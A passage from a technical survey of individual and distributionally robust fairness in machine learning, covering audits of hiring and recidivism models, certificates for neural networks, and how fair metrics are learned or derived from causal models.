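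The ratio of losses can also be large when a confident prediction changes only slightly. With the logarithmic loss, lowering the estimate for a good applicant from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the loss, which is far above the threshold. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.43 multiplies the loss by only 1.22. An employer choosing between applicants would probably care more about the second change.

The error ratio has a related problem, because it allows more unequal treatment in less accurate models. Under a limit of 1.25, a model that is wrong about 4% of people can have a gap of at most 0.01, while one that is wrong about 40% can have a gap of up to 0.1. The logistic regression in the COMPAS audit was wrong about 33% of people, and the worst-case changes raised this to 39%. The ratio is about 1.18, so the model would meet the limit, although it failed the test at 0.0365. (This comparison is not in either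 paper.) An auditor should report the estimated gap and its confidence interval along with the verdict, so that readers can apply a different threshold.

### A hiring platform in use

The audits of COMPAS and Adult examined models that researchers had trained on public datasets. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studied models that employers had used. Its data came from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for each job then recommended applicants or advised against them. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

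Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule, counting a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate was less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference was too large to plausibly be due to chance. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate was .90 of the highest, so the pooled results passed, as pooled results had in an earlier study by researchers at pymetrics.

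The results were different when each job was examined separately. Among positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, 10.62% showed an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. These figures are corrected for testing hundreds of positions, which would otherwise produce many false alarms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on their own group. If the models had selected these applicants at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

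Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the discrepancy with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each type of job, with these results:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
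|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Finance | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |

The finance model fails the rule, but the pooled figures are equal. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They note that the guidance for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, does not address this distinction.

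About 62% of applicants in the records did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis, and the researchers expect their figures to understate the problem. The study also compares selection rates between groups, so it does not show whether a model would treat comparable applicants of different races alike, which is what distributionally robust fairness concerns.

In an audit of changes in output, the two jobs in the table would not cancel out, because the size of a change is never negative. Pooling positions could still dilute a problem confined to a few of them, so the advice to audit each position separately also applies.

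The study also found a harm that separate audits of each model would miss. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If four independent models each rejected 42% of applicants, roughly the average, only about 3% would be rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using the rejection rates at each position, and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. In the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented CVs, by contrast, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. These results support Cen and Raghavan's concern that a popular algorithm can repeatedly underrate the same person. Each model could treat comparable applicants equally and still contribute to this pattern.

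No published audit appears to have tested a deployed system for distributionally robust fairness. Such an audit seems technically possible, because in the pymetrics study the company ran a sample of past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. An auditor could ask the company to score altered records in the same way. Deciding which differences in game results a fair metric should ignore would be harder, since the games have no obvious equivalent of the name on a CV.

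### Newer audit methods

Most recent work on statistical audits concerns group fairness. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, repeatedly drew 1,000 people from standard datasets and found that group measures varied widely between samples, even when the model stayed the same. They propose reporting the worst group difference over a Wasserstein neighbourhood of the data. The mathematics resembles that of distributionally robust fairness, but they aim to protect a group measure against changes in the population, so their transport cost is infinite for any change in the sensitive attribute. Their auditor can change an applicant's experience, for example, but not her race.

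*Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the Wasserstein distance, but to test whether a model is approximately fair to groups while remaining useful enough. It measures how far the data are from a distribution that meets both requirements, whereas FaiTH fixes the distance and measures how much worse the model can perform within it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) aims to reduce the number of queries by having the auditor examine one record at a time and stop when she has enough evidence for a verdict.

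Instead of constructing counterparts, individual-fairness audits commonly compare each person with the most similar real people in the data. Binita Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, shows that small errors in the features can change who these neighbours are, and so change the audit's result, even if the model's predictions stay the same. She proves that a person's neighbours cannot change if the gap in distance between the furthest neighbour and the nearest non-neighbour is more than four times the largest error. This gap may be tiny in crowded parts of a dataset. With five neighbours and comparison scores between 0 and 1, replacing one neighbour can change a person's average score by up to 0.2.

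All these methods assume that the model gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) instead study audits of group parity in which the model's owner may alter the answers to hide bias.

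## Computed certificates for a trained network

An auditor who searches for bad counterparts and finds only a small fairness gap may have missed the comparable people on whom the model does worst. A certificate is a proved upper limit on the gap. Researchers have computed certificates for neural networks only for small tolerances, small networks or slightly different definitions of fairness, and many of these limits are far above the true gap.

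### What a search leaves unproved

For a given λ, a gradient search starts from a person's real features and increases the loss net of transport cost until every small step would lower it. If this net loss is concave, it has a single peak and the search finds it. The loss of a neural network usually has many peaks. Suppose there is a peak with a net gain of 0.05 when an applicant's merit score is lowered by 0.1, and another with a net gain of 0.5 when it is lowered by 0.8. A search from the real score stops at the first peak and records a tenth of the true gain.

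The counterparts that the search finds exist, so they give a lower bound on the worst-case risk. The dual formula, however, gives an upper bound only if the auditor knows each person's exact maximum. If she uses the results of an incomplete search, the total may be above or below the worst-case risk. Starting from many points helps, but every search could still miss the maximum. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* proves that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. This means that no known algorithm can find it quickly for every such network.

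### A penalty steep enough to leave one peak

Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi also gave a condition in that 2017 paper under which the search must succeed. Let L be the largest curvature of the loss, so that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. The penalty λt² has slope 2λt and so curvature 2λ. Subtracting it from the loss leaves a function with curvature at most L − 2λ. If λ is greater than L/2, this curvature is negative everywhere, so the function has only one peak.

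The auditor can then compute an upper bound for any tolerance, but the bound is tight only if λ is close to the dual price, which falls as the tolerance grows. In the earlier merit-score example without the sensitive attribute, the gap is 0.5√ε and the dual price is 0.25/√ε. Suppose the loss curves enough in places to require a λ of at least 2.5. At ε = 0.01 the certificate is 0.05, which equals the true gap. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.275, compared with a true gap of 0.158. For tolerances below 0.01, the auditor can raise λ and keep the bound exact.

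The condition excludes ReLU networks, because the slope of their loss can jump at a point. Sinha and colleagues used smooth units instead. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, the penalised loss was concave for 98% of the training images. They suggest checking the curvature at each training point. This check is only approximate, because a proof needs the condition to hold at every point the search could reach. They describe their method as a heuristic for large budgets. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022), which certifies group fairness when the population changes, also used a smooth network when it applied this certificate for comparison.

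A fair metric creates another difficulty. Moves along the sensitive subspace have no transport cost, so the penalty adds no curvature there, however large λ is. If the free changes form a short list, such as two recorded genders and four races, the auditor can try every combination and search only over the other features. She can't do this for a continuous subspace such as the 25 directions in the toxic-comment experiment. (Sinha and colleagues do not discuss this case, because they assume that every change in the features has a cost.)

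### Boxes instead of searches

*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Matthew Wicker, Vihari Piratla and Adrian Weller, 2023) avoids the search. It first bounds how much a model's output can vary among all the people within a fair distance r of one person. If the squared distance is (x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′), these people lie in an ellipsoid that extends r√Sᵢᵢ in either direction along feature i, so it fits inside a box with the same extents. With r = 0.05 and diagonal entries of S equal to 4 and 1, the box extends 0.1 in either direction along the first feature and 0.05 along the second.

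Interval bound propagation then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take for anyone in the box. The width of the final interval is an upper limit on the change in output. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

The method is fast, but it can overstate how much the output varies. Suppose that one unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is then x₂, which varies by 0.1 in total in the box above. But the interval for the first unit runs from −0.15 to 0.15 and that for the second from −0.1 to 0.1. The method ignores their shared dependence on x₁ and gives a width of 0.5. Wicker and colleagues found that their certificates grew with the size of the network, and they attribute this to looser bounds, not necessarily to less fair models. The box also contains more people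 outside the ellipsoid as the number of features increases.

### From one person to a population

Wicker and colleagues certify a criterion that allows the population to shift by a Wasserstein distance of up to γ. Each person in the shifted population is compared with everyone within distance r to find the largest change in output. The average of these largest changes over the shifted population must stay below a set bound.

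If person i shifts by a distance φᵢ, everybody within r of the new position is within r + φᵢ of the old one. An interval for the larger radius therefore covers both steps. Let w(xᵢ, r + φᵢ) be its width. The upper bound is the solution of

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ, r + φᵢ) subject to (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢᵖ ≤ γᵖ,

where p determines whether the budget limits distances (p = 1) or squared distances (p = 2). The auditor now has to choose only one number per person instead of a value for every feature.

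For a lower bound, they shift people by gradient ascent within the budget and search for a bad counterpart for each. However, they describe searching the whole box, which can return a counterpart further away than the fair distance r. The result is a true lower bound only if the search stays within r.

The upper bound is a certificate only if the solver finds the true maximum. It may not, because a sum of increasing functions can have several peaks. Wicker and colleagues argue that it will, because each width increases with the radius, which they say makes the problem quasi-convex. Suppose two people share a total extra radius of 2, and each one's interval has a width of 0.1 with no extra radius, 0.3 with 1 and 0.9 with 2. Equal shares give an average of 0.3, while giving everything to one person gives 0.5. If small transfers from equal shares lower the average, a solver that starts with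 equal shares will stay at 0.3 and miss the higher value.

The problem appears in their convergence test, which compared the solver with a search over a grid of radii for 50 people. In 6 of 15 cases the solver's answer was lower, by up to 0.033, when typical values were about 0.3. They consider this error tolerable, which is reasonable for an estimate but not for a proof.

The dual gives a way to repair the argument. For every λ ≥ 0, the maximum is at most

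λγᵖ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over φ of { w(xᵢ, r + φ) − λφᵖ }.

Each inner problem involves a single number. Because w never decreases, the expression in braces cannot exceed w(xᵢ, r + b) − λaᵖ for any φ between two grid points a and b. A grid therefore gives a proof however many peaks there are. In the example with two people, λ = 0.4 gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, provided that no radius in between does better. With p = 1 and r = 0, the same bound applies to Yurochkin and Sun's R(h) at a tolerance of γ. (The counterexample and the repair are not in the paper.)

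### A box that leaves out the free moves

Wicker and colleagues say they use the fair metric from SenSR, whose matrix Σ is zero in the sensitive directions. The box formula requires the inverse of Σ, which would be infinite in those directions, so the box should be unbounded there. Their appendix instead uses Σ itself as S. For applicants described by years of experience and a name score, the resulting box lets experience vary by r but keeps the name score fixed.

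If the experiments followed the printed formula, the published certificates leave out changes to which the fair metric assigns zero distance. Correct certificates would be at least as large and possibly much larger, because every feature involved in a sensitive direction would have to vary over its whole permitted range. The 2022 method of Benussi and colleagues does not have this fault, because its formula limits movement in directions where the metric is zero only by the range of values that the features can take.

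### Training with the certificate

Certificates for networks trained in the ordinary way are usually useless because the intervals are too wide. Wicker and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the bound to the training loss. The bound is the average interval width with no shift in the population for F-IBP, the lower bound for a shifted population for L-DIF, and the upper bound for a shifted population for U-DIF.

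The main experiments used American census data from 2015 to 2021, with gender as the protected attribute. The networks had two layers of 256 units. Wicker and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 test people with r = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, for tasks that included predicting whether somebody has a job or health insurance:

| Training | Employment: accuracy | Employment: certificate | Insurance: accuracy | Insurance: certificate |
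|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender column removed | .809 | .999 | .721 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | .743 | .639 | .709 | .899 |
| F-IBP | .743 | .178 | .699 | .288 |
| L-DIF | .738 | .091 | .698 | .136 |
| U-DIF | .724 | .067 | .681 | .071 |

The outputs are probabilities, so a certificate of 1 is uninformative. SenSR's high figures may reflect wide intervals rather than unfair models. On a third task, predicting income, U-DIF reached .042, but accuracy was .725, compared with .820 for training that only removed the gender column. The results do not include the accuracy of a constant model, whose certificate would be zero, so it is hard to tell how much useful information the strictest models retain.

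In a test with 16 units per layer, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grew to almost an order of magnitude as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2. Wicker and colleagues also trained models on data from California and applied them to other states. They set γ to the upper quartile of the distances between pairs of states, so a quarter of the pairs are further apart than the certificate covers. The lower bound closely tracked the worst average among the states, and the upper bound was looser.

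### Exact methods and their cost

Benussi and colleagues get tighter bounds from mixed-integer programming. The programme uses a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each ReLU unit is on or off. The solver divides the possible combinations into groups and discards groups that can't contain the worst case. For smooth units, the programme replaces the exact function with straight-line segments above and below the curve. The solver has a proved upper limit at every stage, so the auditor can stop early and still have a certificate. Benussi and colleagues stopped after 180 seconds, on networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units.

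Wicker and colleagues report that training with this method takes up to 10 hours for a network with 64 units on a machine with several graphics processors. On a laptop, F-IBP took less than five minutes for networks with more than 4,000 units, and L-DIF took less than an hour for 4,096. Their certificate covers only people near those in the data, whereas the mixed-integer certificate covers every possible pair of people, including, in their example, a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small-business loan.

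### Optimisation error and sampling error

Optimisation error is the difference between the computed figure and the true worst case for a given sample. Sampling error is the difference between the sample and the population. More computing can reduce only the optimisation error, and more data can reduce only the sampling error.

| Evidence | Optimisation error | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-flow test | Remains | Controlled for the result of the search |
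| Generalisation theorems | Assumed to be zero | Limited, often very loosely |
| 2017 certificate on a test sample | Removed if λ is large enough | Remains |
| 2023 upper bound | Removed if the solver finds the maximum | Remains without an extra term |
| Mixed-integer bound for all pairs | Removed | Does not arise |

Sinha and colleagues also prove a version of their certificate for the whole population. They concede that its sampling term may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they leave it out of their graphs.

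Wicker and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, and require at least log(2/t)/(2τ²) people to keep the error below τ with probability 1 − t. With 1,000 people and 95% confidence, τ is about 0.043, slightly more than the best income certificate of 0.042. Adding the two gives a limit of about 0.085 for the population. With 10,000 people, τ would fall to 0.014, and the census datasets are large enough for that.

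Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the terms in the average are independent, whereas a shared budget makes each person's radius depend on everybody else's. The dual bound avoids this problem if the auditor fixes λ before drawing the test sample, because each term then depends on only one person. (Neither the calculation for 1,000 people nor this correction is in the paper.)

### Certificates since 2025

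Recent work has mostly certified decisions for particular people or for all inputs, without a shared budget. Ordinary networks rarely pass such tests. Zhang and Sun cite an earlier study that tested whether 25 classifiers change their decisions when only sensitive attributes change. It proved 19 unfair and was inconclusive for the other six.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repair a trained network for 100 chosen people. They first adjust the earlier layers to narrow the intervals. A mixed-integer programme then finds the smallest change to the last layer that puts all of each person's counterparts on the same side of the cut-off. For this step they use bounds that track shared inputs, which reduces the kind of exaggeration in the x₁ + x₂ example.

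Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the share of the 100 people with a conflicting decision fell from 9.2% to zero. The repair took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Across the full datasets, the share fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, but the proof covers only the 100 people and their counterparts. It also covers only decisions, so large differences in scores can remain.

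Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, returns to the worst-case risk with a shared budget. For each transport cost, the method finds the largest increase in loss that a change of that cost could produce for anyone in the sample. It then takes the lowest concave curve on or above these values and evaluates it at the tolerance. The loss can have kinks and jumps, and the transport cost need not be a metric.

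In the earlier sample of four applicants, the largest rise is 0.6, at a transport cost of 0.01. The curve therefore rises in a straight line to 0.6 at a tolerance of 0.01 and then stays flat. At a tolerance of 0.005, the bound is 0.3, while the true gap is 0.1875. The bound is loose because it is calculated as if the model were as sensitive to changes in every applicant's data as it is to changes in the first applicant's.

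Finding the largest rise exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so Chu also gives a version that bounds it layer by layer. That version measures distance with an ordinary norm, which assigns a positive distance to every change, so it does not cover a fair metric that ignores names.

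## Where the fair metric comes from and what its errors cost

Training methods, audits and certificates all take the fair metric as given, and a model that passes under one metric can fail under another. In 2020, *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* described the lack of a widely accepted metric for many tasks as the main barrier to wider use of individual fairness. Researchers have tried to derive metrics from data, from human judgements and from causal models.

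### Directions to ignore

Yurochkin and colleagues describe two ways of finding the sensitive subspace. If the sensitive attribute is known for at least some people, they train a simple classifier to predict it from the other features. The classifier learns a weight vector a_l and an intercept b_l for each group l, and the estimated probability that person x belongs to the group is proportional to exp(a_l · x + b_l). The metric then ignores differences along any linear combination of the weight vectors. Training and using the final model don't require the attribute, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to it.

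The drawback is that a feature can both reveal gender and matter for the job. Suppose the classifier gives years of experience a weight of 0.6 and a hobby score a weight of 0.8, with both features measured in standard deviations. An auditor can then add 1.2 standard deviations of experience to a CV at no transport cost if she also adds 1.6 to the hobby score. A model that rewards experience will therefore look unfair. The same problem could arise with the Adult data, where the classifier could use hours worked and years of education.

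The other method needs no sensitive attribute, only groups of examples that deserve the same treatment, such as a list of first names. It assumes that the numbers φ describing each example follow

φ = Au + Bv + noise,

where u stands for the sensitive characteristics and v for the relevant ones. Members of a comparable group share nearly the same v. Subtracting the group's average therefore removes most of Bv, and what remains is mainly the sensitive part. The method finds the directions in which the remainder varies most and tells the metric to ignore them. For the sentiment experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues removed 50 of the 300 dimensions in this way.

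*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* calls this method FACE and bounds its error with two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples, n, grows. The second does not shrink, because it comes from groups whose members also differ in relevant ways. It equals 1/(r − 1), where r is the variance in the weakest sensitive direction divided by the largest variance from any other source. This term is 0.1 when r = 11 and 1 when r = 2, and a value of 1 is uninformative because two matrices of this kind can never differ by more than 1. The bound also overstates the error because it includes random noise as a source of bias, even though noise of equal size in every direction does not change which directions vary most.

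### Learning from pairs

When people cannot supply clean groups, the same paper proposes asking them whether two examples are comparable. The method for this, EXPLORE, assumes that a person says yes with probability 2/(1 + e^s), where s is the squared fair distance. The probability is 100% at s = 0, 54% at s = 1 and 9% at s = 3. EXPLORE then chooses the matrix Σ that makes the recorded answers most likely. It extracts less information from a large group than FACE does, because it uses only two examples at a time, but inconsistent answers affect it less.

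*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* tested both methods, FACE and EXPLORE, on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The tests measured, for example, whether white-sounding names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American-sounding names do. Of seven stereotyped associations that were statistically significant under ordinary distance, EXPLORE left two significant. FACE with 50 directions removed also left two significant, while harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words, remained.

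The effect of the number of directions removed would be hard to predict. Removing 3 directions left three stereotyped associations statistically significant, and removing 10 left four. An association may also remain after it stops being significant. With 50 directions removed, the link between male names and careers had a p-value of 0.08, just above the usual cut-off, but its standardised size was still 0.53, down from 1.69.

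For the Adult data, the researchers used a rule instead of human judgments to decide which people were comparable. Two people were comparable if they had different genders but were in the same income class, and incomparable if their incomes fell on opposite sides of $50,000. The researchers then removed the direction that predicts gender. SenSR had a balanced accuracy of .794 and a spouse consistency of .966 with this metric, compared with .789 and .934 with the original metric.

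This is not a good definition of comparability, despite the higher scores. Under it, a woman paid $45,000 is incomparable with a man paid $55,000 for the same work, so the learned metric treats whatever distinguishes them as relevant. Removing one gender direction afterwards only partly corrects this.

### Asking people

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, collected human judgements. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and did not rush. Each saw the demographic details and criminal history of the same 200 defendants, rated how likely each defendant was to reoffend on a five-point scale, and decided whether to grant bail. The survey took 71 minutes on average, or about 21 seconds per defendant.

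Wang and colleagues fitted metrics to 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating this ten times with different splits. They compared three learning methods with ordinary distance. One test used sets of three defendants, a, b and c, for which the ratings implied that a was more similar to b than to c, and checked whether the metric also placed a closer to b than to c. The learned metrics did significantly better than ordinary distance on this test, but only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours.

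The paper also reports metrics learned from the commercial COMPAS tool's risk scores. Ordinary distance got 40% of the comparisons wrong, and the best learned metric got 38% wrong. When the comparisons involved larger differences in score, the error rates were 35% and 30%. The paper describes these improvements as large, but the drop from 40% to 38% is smaller than the variation between runs.

On average, the judges granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend, but individual judges' rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%. For defendants rated likely to reoffend, the rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%. The judges therefore had different thresholds for bail, but this does not show that they disagreed about which defendants were alike. Wang and colleagues do not report how often two judges gave the same defendant the same rating, which would be a more useful measure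 of agreement.

The judges' decisions may also not show what they thought was fair. They received an extra ten cents for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant reoffended and lost ten cents for each that did not. Their decisions were right 62.4% of the time. The payments gave them a reason to predict reoffending as well as they could, using race or age if that helped, whether or not they thought it fair. A metric fitted to their answers may describe perceived risk better than it describes who deserves similar treatment.

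*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) uses direct questions about similarity, put to a hypothetical fair-minded judge. The work is theoretical and involves no human subjects. The judge can recognise who is similar to whom without having to explain why, and answers easy questions, such as whether Ann is more like Beth or Carol, along with a few hard ones that ask for a numerical distance.

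The method compares everyone with one representative person r. If D is the judge's true metric, then for any two people x and y the triangle inequality gives

|D(r, x) − D(r, y)| ≤ D(x, y).

The left-hand side is a new metric that never exceeds the true one. If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, the new metric places x and y 0.3 apart, while the true distance could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Two people equally far from r get distance zero even if they are far from each other. Using several representatives and keeping the largest result for each pair recovers more of the true distances.

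To build this metric for N people, the judge first ranks them by distance from r, which takes about N log N easy questions. Once they are ranked, a few numerical answers are enough to label the whole list to within a chosen error. For 1,000 applicants and an error of 0.05, the judge answers roughly 10,000 easy questions and 20 numerical ones, compared with 499,500 numerical ones to label every pair. At 21 seconds each, the pace in the COMPAS survey, the easy questions would still take about 58 hours for one representative. Extending the metric to new applicants also requires assuming that a computer can learn to predict whether someone is within a given distance of r.

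Ilvento assumes a single judge or judges who agree completely, but also discusses disagreement. If the judges differ slightly, the method can use the lowest distance any of them gives. If they differ widely, Ilvento recommends discussion and regards the disagreement as useful, because an argument about two particular applicants is easier to settle than one about fairness in general. Ilvento leaves the choice of judges to public debate.

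These studies are from 2019. In 2026, Demir and colleagues gave pairs of prompts yes-or-no labels, which avoid numerical distances but cover only the pairs on their list.

### What a wrong metric costs

An error in the metric can hide unfairness or create the appearance of it. Suppose postcodes should be irrelevant to a job, but the learned metric gives a change of postcode a squared distance of 0.01. Suppose also that changing the postcode raises a model's loss by 0.3 for every applicant. Under the correct metric, a change of postcode has zero distance, so the fairness gap is 0.3. Under the learned metric, an auditor with a tolerance of 0.001 can change only a tenth of the postcodes and finds a gap of 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.01, she can change all of them and finds a gap of 0.3.

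Distances that are too small let the auditor make more moves, so a fair model may fail the audit, but any model that passes would also pass under the true metric. This is why Ilvento accepts underestimates and tries to avoid overestimates. But a metric that puts everybody at distance zero is also an underestimate, and it would require the same treatment for everyone.

The 2020 generalisation theorem includes a term for such errors. Let δ_c be the largest error in any squared distance, as a share of D². An error of this size changes the net gain from moving a person by at most λδ_cD², where λ is the dual price. Since λ is at most L/√ε, the error in the worst-case risk is at most

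Lδ_cD²/√ε.

Xue and colleagues prove the same limit for an audit of a fixed sample under two different metrics. With L = D = 1 it gives:

| | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric error δ_c = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Metric error δ_c = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| Largest possible gap, L√ε | 0.1 | 0.032 |

The formula does not include the sample size, so collecting more data on applicants reduces this term only if the data also improve the metric. If δ_c shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the metric error eventually exceeds the sampling error.

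The last row shows how accurate the metric must be for the theorem to be useful. If losses change by at most L per unit of distance under both metrics, as Xue and colleagues assume, both fairness gaps lie between zero and L√ε, so they differ by at most L√ε. The theorem's limit on this difference is therefore informative only if δ_cD² is smaller than ε, which means the squared distances must be accurate to within the tolerance. (This comparison is not in either paper.) For the tolerance of 0.001 in the Adult experiment, the error formula for FACE could guarantee this accuracy only if the sensitive variation were more than 1,000 times as large as any other variation.

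Yurochkin and colleagues call their bound crude, and the true effect of an error may be much smaller than the bound. In one respect, though, the bound is too small. They limit the error in squared distance to D² times the difference between the two matrices, where D is the largest fair distance. D should be the largest ordinary distance, which can be far greater because two people can be very far apart in a sensitive direction and still have a fair distance near zero.

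An auditor can run the same audit under several plausible metrics and report how much the gap changes, without relying on the bound. This would show whether the verdict depends on the choice of metric, though not which metric is right.

### A metric based on causes

Learned metrics treat features as positions in space and ignore how one feature affects another. The earlier example from Ehyaei and colleagues, with gender G equal to 1 for men and 0 for women, rests on two equations for education E and income I:

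E = G + e and I = G + 2E + i.

Here e is a person's talent for education and i is their talent for earning, and neither depends on gender. For the man with education 1 and income 1, the equations give e = 0 and i = −2. His female counterpart, with education 0 and income −2, has the same talents, although she is four units away from him in the raw features.

Distance in raw features also exaggerates small differences in talent. If the man had 0.05 more talent for education, his education would rise by 0.05 and his income by 0.1. The total change is 0.15, so if applicants count as similar only when they are less than 0.1 apart, he would not count as similar to the man he was before the change.

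Ehyaei and colleagues therefore define a causally fair dissimilarity function by two conditions. The distance between a person and their twin, the same person with a different sensitive attribute, must be zero. Sufficiently small changes in the other background factors must also produce small distances. If each feature is a function of its causes plus an independent background term, one can meet both conditions by computing everyone's background terms and measuring the distance between those terms. The paper proves that every such function that obeys the triangle inequality has this form.

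This metric can contradict an audit that swaps names. Take a woman with education 1 and income 1, the same as the man. The equations give her talents of e = 1 and i = −1, compared with his 0 and −2, so the causal metric puts them two units apart. It counts her as more talented because she reached the same position despite a disadvantage, and it allows a model to treat her better. An auditor who only changed the name or gender on the man's record would call that discrimination. (The paper does not discuss this pair.)

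The twins also enter the dual problem. For a budget of ε on the unsquared distance, the worst-case risk is the smallest value over λ ≥ 0 of

λε + average of max over twins and changes Δ of { loss after both − λ‖Δ‖ }.

The auditor chooses each person's worst twin at no cost and pays only for the change Δ in talents.

For linear causal models and several common losses, Ehyaei and colleagues solve this problem exactly:

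worst-case risk = average loss of each person's worst twin + εK‖w‖*.

K is the steepest slope of the loss, and w lists how much the model's score changes per unit of each talent. If distance is the sum of the changes in talents, ‖w‖* is the largest entry of w. For example, a model's score might be education plus income. One unit of talent e raises education by 1 and income by 2, so it raises the score by 3. One unit of talent i raises the score by 1, so ‖w‖* is 3. With absolute error as the loss, K is 1, and a budget of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3.

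For these models, the formula replaces the search for bad counterparts, which could miss the worst case if it were incomplete. For other smooth models, the paper gives only an approximation with an error proportional to ε², and this approximation is not a certificate.

The first term of the formula exposes a conflict with the common practice of deleting the gender column. In the example, education plus income changes by 4 between twins even though the model never sees gender. To give twins the same score, the model has to subtract 4 for men, which requires knowing who is a man. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

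In practice the causal equations must be estimated. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that a model trained with an estimated metric approaches the best possible worst-case risk as data accumulate. With a budget on unsquared distance, an error in the distances adds at most 2L times that error, whatever the tolerance. If L is 1 and every distance is accurate to within 0.01, the error adds at most 0.02. With a squared budget, this term again grows as the tolerance shrinks. The metric error may also fall more slowly than the sampling error. If it falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), a hundred times as much data cuts it by a factor of only about 3, but cuts the sampling error by a factor of 10.

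The theorem assumes that the estimated metric converges to the true one. That requires the right causal diagram, background terms that enter each feature additively, and no hidden common causes. If parental wealth affects both education and income but is missing from the data, more records will make the estimated equations more precise but won't correct them.

Ehyaei and colleagues ran experiments on Adult, COMPAS and an artificial dataset, with 100 random seeds. They fitted a linear causal model to each real dataset and trained logistic regressions in several ways. They then measured the share of people who had a counterpart within a distance of 0.05, or 0.01, who received a different decision. Their method had the lowest share in every setting and was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. On the real data, however, training and this measure both rely on the same fitted equations,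 so the test cannot reveal mistakes in them. They also did not compare their method with SenSR or SenSeI, so the results do not show how much the causal metric adds.

### Does the metric beg the question?

Choosing a metric settles moral questions, such as whether a woman deserves credit for overcoming a disadvantage, before any audit begins. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, makes this one of four objections to individual fairness. If the metric depends on prior moral judgements, individual fairness cannot define fairness, because someone must already know what is fair in order to apply it. The other objections are that similar treatment is not enough for fairness, that metrics learned from people may encode their implicit biases, and that for many tasks the relevant values have no common scale.

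Fleisher argues that similar treatment is not enough for fairness by describing a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. It treats everyone alike, but applicants who could have succeeded have a legitimate complaint. The version of distributionally robust fairness that limits the loss itself detects this problem only if enough applicants would have succeeded. If 40% would succeed, the system is wrong about 40% of applicants and fails under any violation bound below 0.4. If only 5% would succeed, it passes with a bound of 0.1. The versions that limit the fairness gap or changes in output can't detect the problem, because both quantities are zero for this system.

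The objection about prior judgements is harder to answer, and advocates of learned metrics mostly accept its premise. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* replies that in many areas people agree more than they disagree. A metric can record what they agree on, for example that a first name should not affect a CV's score, and training can then remove at least those biases. This is a good defence of the metric as a tool, but it does not help where people disagree, as they might about the man and woman with identical records. The people consulted could also agree and be wrong.

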